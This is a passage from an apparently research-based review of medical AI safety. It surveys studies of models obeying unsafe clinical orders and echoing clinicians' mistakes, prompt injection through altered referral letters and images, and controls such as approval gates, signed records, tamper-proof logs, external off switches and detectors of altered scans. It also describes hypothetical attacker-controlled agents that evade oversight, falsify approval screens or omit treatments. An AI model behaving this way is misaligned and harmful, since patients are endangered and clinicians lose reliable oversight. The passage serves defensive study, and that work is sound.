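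Much of the problem has little to do with rank, however. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2026), in *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions*, a preprint, tested how 20 models responded to requests to do something unsafe. In one example, a patient's chart calls for repeat blood tests within a week, but the model receives a request not to arrange them, to reduce workload. The model then chooses among four actions, two of them unsafe. When the order came from a superior, the models chose an unsafe action 16.0% of the time. That looks like obedience to authority, but the rate was 14.3% when the prompt added no social pressure. In the cases based on real discharge plans, it was 44.4% even without pressure. (These rates are for models that had no safety reminder, which lowered them.)

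So the models often complied with an unsafe request whoever made it, and not always out of ignorance. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When Helpfulness Backfires*, found that leading models complied with up to 100% of requests that misrepresented how equivalent drugs relate to each other, even when the models had the knowledge to recognise the requests as illogical.

A clinician can cause the same failure without meaning to. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, gave AI models 61 case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, along with a clinician's list of possible diagnoses that left out the right one. Although they told the models to do their own analysis, the right diagnosis appeared in the AI's list 5.4 percentage points less often than when the AI worked alone, on average across 21 versions of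 eight models. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points and Gemini 3 Pro almost none, so the choice of model matters. An expert's list that included the right diagnosis raised the average by 20.4 points, but part of that gain may be copying.

The models also repeated dangerous next steps from the flawed reasoning. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the steps that expert raters thought could lead to death, and Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting repeated 11.1%. A doctor who tells the AI what she thinks before asking for a second opinion may therefore get her own mistake back as if it were an independent finding. Sharing her view first creates the covariance that Strigini and colleagues described.

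Clinicians may not be able to tell from an AI's stated confidence that its answer is wrong. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* tested five models on dental cases. When the prompt presented a wrong diagnosis as a specialist's opinion, the models' accuracy fell to 35.5%, but their stated confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers.

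The "domain specialist" in Zhu and colleagues' experiment was only a line of text, and anyone who can give the model text could write it. Deferring to whoever sounds like a doctor therefore doesn't keep doctors in charge, because it gives an impostor as much authority as a consultant and more than a real junior doctor. To protect its clinicians' authority, a hospital has to use something outside the conversation, such as logins and permissions that the model cannot change, to establish who is giving an order.

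A consultant whose identity has been checked can still be wrong. She should be able to overrule the AI's warning about a drug interaction. But if the AI drops the warning as soon as she disagrees, she loses information that might have changed her mind.

### The ordinary rate of harmful advice

Clinicians also have to catch dangerous advice when nobody is attacking the AI. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested 31 models on 100 real cases in which a doctor had asked a specialist for advice. Physicians rated 4,249 possible actions in these cases for benefit and harm. The worst model made at least one error with the potential for severe harm in 22.2% of cases, and the best did so in 8.7%.

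In the invented example, 20 of the 1,000 recommendations were wrong in normal operation. Wu and colleagues' results would mean a potentially severe error in 87 to 222 of every 1,000 cases. These rates aren't directly comparable, because a single case can involve many recommendations and the cases in Wu and colleagues' study were difficult enough that doctors had referred them. The best model scored higher on safety than ten internal medicine physicians who worked without AI. Recommending nothing would have been worse than following any of the models, with potential for severe harm in about one case in 3.5.

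Omissions, such as failing to recommend a critical test, made up 76.6% of the severe errors. Some of this reflects the design of the benchmark, since choosing actions at random would have given 63.9%. Still, the result is a problem for anyone who relies on overrides. A doctor can reject a wrong drug that the AI recommends, but if it leaves out a test, she has to think of the test herself.

Lee and colleagues' attacks all added something visible to the advice, such as a drug. An attacker could instead get the AI to leave something out, such as the blood tests in Omar and colleagues' example. Models already produce many incomplete plans, so a clinician would have little reason to suspect that an attack caused this one.

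### How realistic the tests are

Some clinicians object that experiments like these bear little resemblance to medical practice. In *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, Chang, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) reviewed 33 studies that tested how medical language models cope with misleading or altered input. They judged that only 11 simulated something a clinician might plausibly ask in routine work. They rated 19 implausible, 15 of them because the prompts involved deceptive intent. One of those 15 was the oncology study of instructions hidden in images.

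This criticism largely doesn't apply to research on attacks. Deception is implausible in doctors' normal use of AI, but an attack consists of deception, so the review's criteria would class even a perfectly realistic simulation of an attack as implausible. Chang and colleagues accept that stress tests are useful for finding technical weaknesses, and argue that they answer a different question from tests of routine use.

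The objection applies more strongly to the details of particular experiments. Chang and colleagues found that nearly all the studies tested models with isolated prompts, whereas real doctors revise a diagnosis as new information arrives. Omar and colleagues turned clinical decisions into multiple-choice questions but did not give them to human staff, so their results can't show whether nurses or junior doctors would have obeyed less often than the models. When Lee and colleagues tested the flagship models, they assumed that the attacker had already compromised the patient's browser. Their success rates apply only after that step, and they did not measure how often attackers achieve it.

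The number of patients harmed would therefore also depend on how often an attack reaches a conversation and how often someone follows the resulting advice, so 94.4% is not an estimate of it. If an attack reached one conversation in 10,000 and people followed the unsafe advice half the time, a million conversations would produce about 47 harmful decisions. If attacks were 100 times more common, there would be about 4,700. Tests on models alone cannot show which figure is closer to the truth.

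## Engineering tests of controls that do not depend on the clinician noticing

*Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* describes an experiment with a hostile chatbot in which 190 physicians made at least one harmful decision, and 141 of them reported nothing unusual about the AI. Hospitals therefore need some controls that work when nobody suspects an attack. Researchers have tested several on medical tasks, including safety reminders, rule checks, measures of a model's uncertainty and detectors of altered images. Approval gates, signed records, protected logs and off switches come largely from general software security, and the medical examples in that literature are mostly worked illustrations rather than trials.

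### Telling the AI to be careful

The cheapest control is a sentence in the model's instructions. In some runs of their test of 20 models, Omar and colleagues added a reminder to verify or escalate if a choice conflicted with policy or patient safety. Harmful choices fell from 16.6% without a reminder to 10.1% with one. Market Business News, which covered the journal version of the study, adds that reminders helped 19 of the 20 models. (The preprint's separate rates for each kind of social pressure, from 14.3% to 16.0%, are all below the overall 16.6%, which is impossible for an average. The supplement's counts suggest that they leave out the milder of the two unsafe options.)

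Reminders helped most in the cases based on real discharge plans. The models chose a harmful action in 46.6% of these cases without a reminder and 24.5% with one. In the made-up cases, the rate fell from 10.6% to 7.2%.

In *LLMs Can Do Medical Harm*, the supplement to the preprint, Omar reports that the reminder came after the unsafe pressure and just before the answer options, which is probably a favourable position. In a hospital product, the reminder might sit in standing instructions, pages away from the unsafe request. The supplement also reports that when a superior gave the order in the made-up cases, reminders cut harmful choices by about 4 percentage points but raised escalations from 27.5% to 41.1%. The share of runs in which the model simply took the safe action fell from 61.0% to 51.4%. Most of the extra escalations therefore seem to have replaced safe actions, and on a ward each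 one would take up somebody's time.

The models were also inconsistent. Market Business News reports that in about a fifth of the groups of ten repeated runs, the answers did not all fall into the same category, and some groups included both safe and harmful answers. If a model refuses a dangerous request once in a hospital's test, the hospital cannot assume it will refuse again, and an attacker can repeat the request.

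An earlier experiment from the same hospital system had a similar result. Researchers inserted a made-up medical term into questions for six chatbots. Without safeguards, the chatbots elaborated on false details in up to 83% of cases (Medical Economics, 2025). Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation* reports that a one-line caution significantly reduced these errors but did not eliminate them.

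Reminders are vulnerable to an attacker because they reach the model in the same stream of text as the attack, and so do permissions written into a prompt. *Permit* (2026) tested a small language model that answered questions about medical records and had written instructions about what each user could see. Under prompt injection, the model disclosed forbidden information 14.0% of the time. Two versions of a method that builds the permissions into the model's internal processing reduced this to 1.0% and 2.2%. A hospital that wants a limit no text can override has to enforce it in software outside the model.

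### Permission to draft but not to send

An invented case shows how such limits work. An 81-year-old woman comes to hospital with a blood clot in her leg, and an AI agent reads her referral letter to prepare an order for an anticoagulant (a drug that prevents clotting). Someone has altered the letter to give her kidney function as 85 millilitres per minute, which is near normal, and her weight as 70 kg. Her kidney function is actually 22 millilitres per minute, which is severely reduced, and she weighs 45 kg.

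The drug leaves the body through the kidneys. The hospital's rule is 1 mg per kilogram twice a day, or once a day if kidney function is below 30. The agent works out a dose of 70 mg twice a day from the letter. The patient should get 45 mg once a day, so the proposed daily dose is about three times too high. This error could easily happen, given how often models accepted fabrications in hospital notes in the study The Straits Times covered.

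The hospital's first control is to let the agent draft orders but not send them. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (2025) describes several medical agents that draft orders and then wait for a clinician to sign. The hospital should set this limit in the agent's account on its systems, so that the pharmacy's software refuses any order that comes from the agent alone. Then, even if the letter causes the agent to try to send an order, the order will not go through.

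The hospital can also limit what the agent reads. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) warns that connections to health records typically grant broad access. In its design for a hospital documentation agent, a gate checks each request before the agent retrieves anything and allows only the records the task needs. This would stop a malicious letter from making the agent open other patients' files. It wouldn't correct the anticoagulant dose, because the task requires the agent to read the referral letter.

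*Accessed, never disclosed* (2026) tested gates of this kind on medical agents. Before an agent opened protected health information, a language model judged whether the task required it. A gate that ran on a different model from the agent's was less likely to allow unnecessary access, and less likely to block necessary access, than one that ran on the same model. That fits the theoretical case for checks that fail separately. But the patient records were synthetic, and the study did not test indirect prompt injection or agents that look for a way around a refusal. The paper also recommends a simpler measure where feasible, withholding the record-reading tool from tasks that don't need it.

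### An approval that covers one order

The woman's order is now a draft, and an approval gate stands between it and the pharmacy. *Before the Tool Call* (2026), a paper on general software, sets out the logic of such a gate:

authorize(proposed action, agent's identity and limits, rules) → (decision, signed log entry)

The gate decides whether to allow, deny or escalate an agent's action. The same inputs always produce the same decision, because no AI model takes part in it. If the agent's credentials have expired or the rules are unavailable, the gate denies the action. The action cannot run unless the gate allows it.

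*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a design in which the gate also receives a record of whether an instruction came from the person the agent works for or from something the agent retrieved, along with the action's value and whether it is reversible. The gate sends lawful but consequential actions to a human, which would include an anticoagulant order based on an outside letter.

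If the agent writes the approval screen, the doctor may read "standard dose, kidney function normal". An attacker who controls the agent could even show her one dose and send the pharmacy another. So separate software builds the screen from the order, showing the patient, drug, dose and frequency exactly as the pharmacy will receive them. It also fetches the latest kidney result from the laboratory without involving the agent, so the doctor sees "70 mg twice a day" next to a kidney function of 22.

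A clinician's approval must apply only to the order she signs. When she signs, the software computes a digital signature from the patient's identity, the drug and the full dosing instructions. If the AI agent later changes the dose or moves the approval to another patient, the signature no longer matches and the pharmacy's software rejects the order.

*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) describes a similar design for prescribing controlled drugs. The agent must collect signed statements from the health record, a drug interaction service and the register of prescribers' licences. Each statement carries an expiry time and the identifier of one intended prescription, so the agent can't reuse it for another. All three statements could be true and the anticoagulant dose could still be wrong for the patient's kidneys, so in her case the hospital would also want a signed kidney test result.

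The gate proves that the doctor approved the order, but not that she thought about it. Some designers would therefore add an AI model to judge the order first. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) tests this idea by planting faults in the actions of medical agents. Only three of the 300 tasks in its benchmark originally required medication orders, so the researchers added 15 more about replacing magnesium and potassium. The resulting 18 tasks are a small basis for deciding how to safeguard a hospital's prescribing. The simulated record system also acknowledges orders without saving them, so the judges assess only proposed actions, not the effects of carrying them out.

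*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) objects to AI judges on principle. If the same order can pass on Monday and fail on Tuesday, an auditor can't reproduce the decision, and the hospital can't say what its gate guarantees. This is a good argument for fixed rules where a number, such as a dose, captures the danger, but it is weaker for free text. *Accessed, never disclosed* recommends a gate for cases where software must infer a request's purpose from unstructured text, which a fixed rule can't do well.

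### Fixed dose and interaction rules

A dose rule can stop the woman's order even if the doctor is too tired to notice the mismatch. It checks the ordered dose of 70 mg twice a day against the laboratory's figure of 22, finds that the drug should be given only once a day, and blocks the order. An interaction rule similarly compares the new drug with a list of what the patient already takes. Neither rule can be trusted if it takes its data from the altered letter.

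Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran (2026), in *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk*, tested a broader set of fixed rules on the outputs of five language models. The rules checked the output's format and whether the model had exceeded its authority, left out anything required, misused its tools, or given inconsistent answers. These are mostly rules of procedure, so the study doesn't directly test dose limits.

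The team tested the rules in two ways. In the first, the system withheld any output that it could not verify or repair and referred the case to a clinician. At most 6% of the outputs that reached the user broke a rule, whichever model was used. In the second, no clinician was available and the system delivered the outputs it could not repair. Between 0% and 50% of the outputs that reached the user broke a rule, depending on the model.

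The figures are low partly because the system withheld the outputs that its own rules had flagged. An emergency physician's review of 50 outputs from a larger model is more informative. Of the 30 that the rules had allowed, the physician judged 5 potentially harmful, including 2 that could have been catastrophic. All five involved faulty clinical reasoning, such as a misread laboratory result or an inappropriate drug. With one reviewer and 30 outputs, the true share of allowed outputs that are potentially harmful could plausibly be from 7% to 34%, but it is unlikely to be negligible.

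None of the 20 withheld outputs was harmful, but all lacked critical information because the replacement text only told the reader to consult a provider. Safety therefore depended on a clinician being free to take over. Fewer than half of the outputs from the weakest model, Qwen 2.5 7B, reached the user without a clinician's involvement, compared with more than 99% of those from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Wu and colleagues also put the models under simulated pressure from authority and removed information from cases, and the rules held. They don't report a test with falsified records.

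In the invented case, the agent responds to the blocked order by proposing 70 mg once a day. This satisfies the kidney rule and would be within the limit of 1 mg per kilogram for a 70 kg patient. But the woman weighs 45 kg, so the dose is still more than one and a half times what it should be. Although every control works as its designers intended and the approval screen shows the order accurately, the doctor signs it and the pharmacy dispenses it.

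| What the attacker arranges | What happens to the order |
|---|---|
| The letter overstates her kidney function | The rule uses the laboratory's result and blocks the order |
| The letter overstates her weight | The dose is within the limit for the false weight and passes |
| The letter leaves out a recent stomach bleed | The dose is correct for her size and kidneys and passes |
| The laboratory's stored result is also false | The rule and the doctor see the same false number, and the order passes |
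| The agent changes the dose after the doctor signs | The signature no longer matches, and the pharmacy rejects the order |
| The agent proposes no anticoagulant | There is no order, so neither the gate nor the dose rule does anything |

Weighing the patient would fix the second problem, and asking her about bleeding might fix the third. The omission in the last row is harder to catch because all these controls respond to something the AI proposes. Omissions were the most common kind of severe error in the NOHARM benchmark, and to catch them a hospital needs a rule that starts from the patient's condition. For example, software could alert a doctor whenever a patient with a confirmed clot has neither an anticoagulant order nor a recorded reason for not having one.

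### Signed images and records

The hospital could also have rejected the letter before the agent read it. A digital signature is a code that software computes from a file and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the file hasn't changed since the key's holder signed it. If the referring clinic had signed the original letter, the altered version would have failed this check. A scanner could likewise sign each image when it takes it. If someone later inserted a cancer into a mammogram, as Zhou and colleagues' software did, the signature would no longer match.

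A valid signature doesn't make the contents true. If the attacker changed the woman's weight in the clinic's own records, the clinic would sign a false letter and the hospital would accept it. Signing also doesn't help when a poisoned model misreads a genuine scan.

The hospital must also decide what to do with files that have no signature. Many referring clinics won't have the software, so staff will want a way to accept unsigned letters. An attacker could then bypass the check by removing the signature. A sensible compromise might be to let clinicians read unsigned letters but prevent the agent from using any number in them to calculate a dose.

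### Logs the AI cannot edit

If the woman bleeds and somebody investigates, the agent's own account will be of little use if an attacker controls the agent. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) examines how to support a claim that a log is complete and unaltered. Another party has to hold the keys and a checkpoint, which is a saved state of the log for later comparison. Otherwise, whoever controls the log could rewrite it and sign it again. Investigators also need a second record that the agent doesn't write, because a correctly signed log can still leave something out.

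In the invented case, the pharmacy's dispensing record serves this purpose. If the pharmacy dispensed a drug and the agent's log contains no order for it, the log is incomplete. Comparing the two records cannot reveal an event that is missing from both.

An intact log can also lack the details an investigation needs. A draft internet standard for AI agents lists seven minimum items for an audit record, and *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* points out that they include the requested action but not the details that determine its effect. A hospital that kept only those items would know that the agent had ordered an anticoagulant, but not the dose. *Auditable Agents* (2026) notes that such systems often record who carried out an action more reliably than the chain of delegation behind it. Here, the log might correctly name the agent and the doctor who signed, but omit the letter. The hospital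 should therefore keep a copy of every document the agent used.

Logs usually come too late to protect the first patient, but they can be used to find other affected patients, for example by listing every order that relied on a letter from the same clinic.

### An off switch outside the AI

Once the hospital suspects an attack, it has to be able to stop the agent without the agent's cooperation. Ditz and colleagues warn that a powerful agent under an attacker's control might try to evade oversight. A "stop" button that sends the agent a message is therefore a poor design.

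It is safer to cut off the agent's access. The hospital suspends the agent's credentials on its own systems, and the gate in *Before the Tool Call* then denies everything the agent proposes. The software may keep running, but it can no longer open a record or submit a draft. Suspending the credentials doesn't recall anything already sent. If the doctor has signed the woman's order, the pharmacy will fill it unless the switch also holds the agent's recent orders.

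An off switch limits how long an attack lasts, but unlike a dose rule, it does nothing until a person or an automated system triggers it. The woman still needs treatment for her clot once the AI is off, so the hospital needs a way to prescribe for her without it.

### When the AI asks for help

Unlike all the controls described so far, which are meant to contain the AI, deferral relies on the AI to help supervise itself by handing a case to a human when it rates its own confidence as low.

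The usual method is a confidence threshold. Suppose a model reads 1,000 electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity) and gets 50 wrong. It gives each reading an uncertainty score, and the hospital sends every reading above a chosen score to a cardiologist. If 150 readings exceed that score, including 40 of the 50 wrong ones, the cardiologist corrects those 40 and misses the other 10 because she never sees them. A lower threshold would catch more errors but send her more ECGs.

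Now an attacker alters 50 ECGs that the model would have read correctly, so that it confidently misreads them. The model makes 100 wrong readings in total, but the threshold still catches only 40 and misses 60. The cardiologist receives the same 150 ECGs as before, so she cannot tell from her workload that anything has changed.

Running several models on the same ECG may help. If they disagree, the system treats the reading as uncertain and sends it to a clinician. But models often fail together, which is the covariance problem again. Wiedeman and Wang (2024) explain in *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification* that models trained on the same task tend to learn the same fragile patterns, which mean nothing to a human but happen to correlate with a diagnosis. An alteration that fools one model therefore often fools the rest, and when they all agree on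 the wrong answer, the system doesn't send the case to a clinician.

Wiedeman and Wang tried to build groups of models whose members fail differently. One method penalises a model during training if its internal features resemble those of the others. Another splits each ECG by frequency, so that one model learns from slow changes in the signal and another from fast ones. They tested both methods on a dataset of single-channel ECGs and a dataset of 12-channel ones, against attackers who knew the models' inner workings. Some attacks produced smooth, plausible-looking ECGs.

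The researchers scored deferral by measuring how often a model was uncertain when it was wrong, and how often it was right when it was certain. In the invented example, the model was uncertain about 80% of its errors before the attack and 40% after it. They averaged such measures over all possible thresholds, so their results didn't depend on choosing a convenient one.

On the single-channel ECGs, combining the two methods gave the best overall match between the models' certainty and their correctness under the stronger attacks. Penalising similar features added only about 10 minutes to roughly six hours of training per model, and splitting the signal added no noticeable time. The best-known alternative, training models on examples of attacks, also made them more robust, but on the 12-channel ECGs it made them considerably less accurate on recordings that had not been attacked.

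This study is evidence that a group of models with different designs can make deferral harder to defeat. But it tested only altered ECGs, and different designs may not protect the models if they all learn from the same poisoned training data. No cardiologist took part, so the study can't show what happens to the cases the models refer.

*AI-Instigated Human Oversight* (Roy, 2026) proposes a system that assesses its own uncertainty, context and ethical alignment and calls in a clinician when something looks wrong, so clinicians need not watch every case. Roy presents it as a concept that still needs testing in practice. If the self-assessment runs inside a system that an attacker controls, the attacker may be able to disable it so that no clinician is called.

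The anticoagulant order shows a different weakness, which affects even a perfectly honest model. The agent has no reason to be unsure, because it has a letter that clearly states the patient's kidney function and weight, and the dose follows from them by simple arithmetic. Its confidence in the calculation is justified, but the patient is still in danger because the information it started with was false.

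For both reasons, at least some cases should go to a clinician regardless of the AI's confidence. A hospital could require review of every anticoagulant order for a patient with poor kidney function. It could also have separate software pick a random sample of confident outputs for checking. A random sample would rarely catch an attack on one patient, but it could reveal a widespread one.

Wu and colleagues at Duke also tried adding an AI "critic" meant to help route cases. It scored 0.632 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, below their target of 0.70. It added nothing to a system that already had fixed rules and a good procedure for repairing faulty outputs.

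An attacker can also exploit deferral by making the model unsure about everything. The cardiologist in the example would then receive all 1,000 ECGs. If the hospital loosened the threshold in response, more of the real errors would get through.

### Detecting altered images

A separate model can check images for signs of tampering before the diagnostic model gives its answer. Joel, Avesta and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models*, trained models to tell whether a scan showed cancer, attacked them with faint changes to the pixels, and compared five detectors. The table gives results for one type of attack, using the detector that did best against it.

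| Scans | Diagnostic accuracy, normal images | Diagnostic accuracy, altered images | Detector's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest CT | 75.4% | 25.6% | 100% |
| Mammograms | 76.4% | 23.9% | 100% |
| Brain MRI | 92.4% | 7.65% | 90.0% |

A simpler detector reached only 67.1% on the same mammograms, and all the detectors did worse when the alterations were very small. Joel and colleagues offer some reassurance, since these alterations are also less likely to change the diagnosis.

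They then removed the images that the detector flagged and measured the diagnostic model's accuracy on a mixture of normal and altered scans. Accuracy rose from about 50% to 75.6% for CT and 76.4% for mammograms, roughly what the models achieved without an attack. For brain MRI, it reached only 74.1%, whereas training the diagnostic model on altered images gave 87.9%. Combining the two methods gave 80.0% for MRI, which was worse than training on altered images alone.

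These attacks targeted the diagnostic model, not the detectors. An attacker who knows about a detector could try to fool it as well. The detectors learned to recognise faint changes across an image, and the study did not test them on scans in which someone had inserted or removed a tumour.

Half the images in the test sets were altered, a far higher share than in a hospital's workload. Suppose a detector catches every altered scan and wrongly flags 1% of normal ones. In a department that reads 10,000 scans a year, one of them altered, it would raise 101 alarms, 100 of them false. A radiologist who has dismissed the first fifty may check the next one less carefully.

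## Reader studies: can radiologists recognise altered images?

Software detectors miss some altered images and flag some genuine ones, so radiologists may have to judge for themselves whether a scan is real. Looking at an altered scan again shows them the same false evidence. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review, points out that the problem then includes whether the evidence is authentic as well as whether it is interpreted accurately.

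### Who an alteration can fool

Some alterations mislead only the model. Pal, Narayanan and colleagues generated slightly altered chest X-rays to make AI models misread them (*Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, 2026). In tests for a partly collapsed lung, the models' performance fell to about the level of guessing or below. Clinicians' interpretation stayed the same for 95.9% of the altered images. A radiologist who reads such an X-ray herself will probably catch the AI's error, but she may read it too late if the hospital uses the AI to prioritise her X-rays.

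Some alterations affected clinicians as well as the models. When the models were used to detect 15 diseases at once, clinicians' interpretation stayed the same for only 73.8% of the images.

Zhou and colleagues built software to add cancers to mammograms or remove them, aiming to fool people as well as AI. They used mammograms from 1,284 women. An AI model that had classified 363 test images correctly misclassified the altered versions of 251 of them (69.1%). These included 42 of the 44 images with a cancer removed and 209 of the 319 with one added.

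### Radiologists who don't suspect anything

In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) asked three radiologists to diagnose 80 lung CT scans without telling them that 60 had been altered. Thirty of the scans had one or more cancers added, and 30 had every nodule removed. The radiologists diagnosed cancer in 99% of the patients with added cancers and declared 94% of those with removed cancers healthy. They read the genuine scans accurately, detecting cancer in 29 of 30 readings of scans that showed it and never diagnosing it in a healthy patient.

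The radiologists spent about ten minutes on each scan. Afterwards, only one mentioned anything abnormal, which was noise where the software had removed a cancer. They had been searching for nodules rather than signs of tampering, and Mirsky and colleagues suggest that this may be a case of inattentional blindness, in which someone absorbed in one task misses something obvious but unrelated.

Radiologists can also overlook images that are entirely fake. In *The Rise of Deepfake Medical Imaging*, Tordjman (2026) and colleagues gave 17 radiologists from six countries 154 X-rays, half of them made by ChatGPT. The radiologists rated each image's quality and made a diagnosis, without knowing the study's purpose. Seven of the 17 (41%) reported that some images were AI-generated. The other ten did not, although every second image was fake. (The 41% is a share of radiologists, not of fake images detected.)

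JUCM, an urgent care journal, reports that the radiologists' diagnoses were about 92% accurate on both fake and real images. This is a problem for detection because the radiologists reliably saw the disease or injury that the fakes were meant to show.

### Radiologists who have been warned

For their second trial, Mirsky and colleagues told the same three radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans. Added cancers still fooled them in 60% of readings, and removed cancers in 87%. (The paper also gives figures of 70% and 90%, which seem to include the results of an AI model.) The 60% and 87% figures are rough because each comes from only 15 readings, but the warning seems to have helped much more with added cancers than with removed ones.

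A plausible reason for this is that an added tumour gives the radiologist something to examine, while a removed one leaves what looks like ordinary lung. One of the three radiologists also noticed a pattern that revealed several of the added tumours. The radiologists recognised only 2 of the 30 removals they assessed, and they suspected a removal in five places where there had been none. However, Zhou and colleagues' readers showed no such gap. Before any training, they recognised an average of 46% of mammograms with added cancer and 43% of those with cancer removed.

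Other radiologists who had been warned about fakes did better than chance, but not well enough to be a dependable safeguard. After Tordjman and colleagues told the 17 radiologists that some X-rays were fake, they correctly sorted 75% of the images as real or fake, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They sorted 70% correctly in a second set, made by a program that specialises in chest X-rays. RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) reports that years of experience made no difference. In *GazeVaLM* (Wong, Tliba and colleagues, 2026), 16 radiologists sorted 80.1% of 60 chest X-rays correctly.

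Overall accuracy doesn't show how many fakes get through, so it is more useful to score fake and genuine images separately. Three more studies allow this. *Towards Generalizable Tumor Synthesis* (2024) tested four radiologists on CT scans with real or computer-made tumours. *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested another four on 1,600 chest X-rays. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists can identify three out of four AI-generated images* describes a study in which 182 radiologists each judged 30 images of various kinds.

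| Study | Fake images | Fakes recognised | Genuine images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, before training | Mammograms with cancer added or removed | 29–71% | 61–100% |
| *Towards Generalizable Tumor Synthesis* | Liver CT scans with added tumours | 32–53% | 98–100% |
| Wang and colleagues | Chest X-rays made by AI | 45% | 92% |
| AuntMinnie | Various scans made by AI | 75% | 83% |

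Part of the variation probably comes from how the researchers made the fakes. Wang and colleagues had AI models create some X-rays from a written description alone, and others by adding disease to a real, normal X-ray. The radiologists recognised 56.1% of the first kind and 34.0% of the second. Tordjman told RSNA that wholly synthetic images often look "too perfect", with overly smooth bones and unnaturally straight spines. A real scan with one small alteration lacks those clues because it still shows the patient's own bones. Studies of wholly synthetic images may therefore overestimate how well radiologists would detect a tumour added to a real patient's scan.

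### What training changed

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether radiologists could learn to recognise altered mammograms. Five breast imaging specialists first labelled 436 images, half fake, as real, not real or unsure. They then studied 100 examples, each showing a real mammogram, its altered version and the difference between them. Nobody explained what to look for. Finally, they labelled 440 new images, again half fake.

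| Reader's experience | Fakes recognised, before → after | Genuine images accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29% → 30% | 94% → 85% |
| 13 years | 51% → 65% | 65% → 49% |
| 12 years | 35% → 51% | 100% → 97% |
| 7 years | 71% → 70% | 94% → 95% |
| Under 1 year | 44% → 27% | 61% → 65% |
| Average | 46% → 49% | 83% → 78% |

Zhou and colleagues say the training "showed promise", but I think the average results barely support this. On average, the five readers recognised slightly more fakes afterwards but also rejected slightly more genuine images. Only the reader with 12 years' experience clearly improved. The reader with 13 years' experience recognised 14 percentage points more of the fakes but accepted 16 points fewer of the genuine images, which suggests that she mainly became more suspicious. The least experienced reader got much worse at recognising fakes.

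The training was a short, unguided session, and better teaching might help more. Giving readers more time probably wouldn't be enough by itself, because the two who spent the longest on the test images were also the least accurate overall, both before and after the training.

### Why a test is not a normal shift

The warned radiologists knew they were looking for fakes, which made up half of the images in the mammography test and 80% of those in Wang and colleagues' study. In normal practice, a radiologist might go years without encountering a fake and has no particular reason to suspect any given scan.

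Judging whether an X-ray is real is a different task from making a diagnosis. Wong and colleagues tracked radiologists' eyes as they did both with the same X-rays. The radiologists first made diagnoses without knowing that half the images were fake, and spent an average of 26.5 seconds on each. About ten days later, they judged whether each image was real, which took 8.9 seconds, and their eyes made somewhat larger jumps across the image. A high score on the second task therefore doesn't show that radiologists would notice a fake while making a diagnosis.

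False alarms also matter more in a hospital than in an experiment, because calling a genuine image fake could delay a patient's treatment. Suppose a department reads 10,000 chest X-rays, ten of them fake, and its radiologists perform as well as those in Wang and colleagues' test. They would catch four or five of the fakes and wrongly suspect about 760 genuine X-rays. Mirsky and colleagues suggest that radiologists who know they are likely to be wrong may choose not to report their suspicions.

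Asking readers whether images have been altered can itself make them suspicious. In an earlier session, Zhou and colleagues gave their readers 100 mammograms without telling them that all were genuine. The share of images that a reader did not judge to be real ranged from 8% to 47%.

In other ways, these tests are harder than real work. Zhou and colleagues reduced the resolution of their mammograms, and Wang and colleagues cropped their X-rays and converted them to ordinary picture files. A radiologist at work usually has better images and may also have the patient's notes and earlier scans.

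### Finding something else to compare

Radiologists can find it easier to spot a fake when they see it beside a genuine image. Wang and colleagues took fakes that their radiologists had missed and showed each one next to a real X-ray of the same disease. When asked which was fake, the radiologists chose correctly 79.1% of the time for one AI model's images and 84.4% for the other's. Guessing would have given 50%, so if they guessed whenever they couldn't tell, they recognised about 58% and 69% of the fakes.

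Radiologists may not recognise a fake that shows healthy tissue. In *MieDB-100k* (2026), three medical experts compared 100 pairs of healthy images, each with one real image and one made by AI. They usually chose the option that the two were equally good, and picked out the AI-made image in only 8% to 15% of pairs.

In both experiments, the comparison could only help radiologists notice that an image looked artificial. A patient's earlier scan can show that the content of a new one is wrong, even if the new scan looks natural. If a lung tumour was visible in March and has vanished by June without treatment, the radiologist has good reason to doubt the June scan. Earlier scans are less useful for detecting an added tumour, because real tumours also appear where there was nothing before. None of these reader studies measured how much a patient's earlier scans help.

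An added tumour at least tends to prompt more tests. The radiologists in Mirsky and colleagues' study thought all the patients with added cancers needed follow-up and a third needed an immediate biopsy or surgery. A biopsy could show that there was no cancer, but the patient would still have gone through the fear and the procedure. Surgery without a biopsy first could do much more harm.

A tumour removed from the image is more dangerous in this respect, because a clear scan often ends the investigation. The hospital therefore needs a reason other than the scan to keep investigating. For example, if a patient is coughing up blood and losing weight, the doctor should be willing to order another scan on a machine the attacker can't reach, even though the first looks normal.

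Repeating every scan would be impractical, and for X-rays and CT it would expose patients to more radiation. Hospitals could routinely check proof of origin, such as a digital signature from the scanner. Software may also help choose which scans to repeat, since the detector in *Toward Medical Deepfake Detection* (2025) outperformed human experts at recognising synthetic medical images.

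## Experiments that gave clinicians deliberately wrong AI advice

A radiologist who reads an altered scan sees false evidence. Researchers have also run experiments in which the case details are accurate and only the AI's advice is wrong, so clinicians who assess the case themselves have a fair chance of catching the error. These experiments measure how often clinicians act on bad advice.

### A chatbot with harmful instructions

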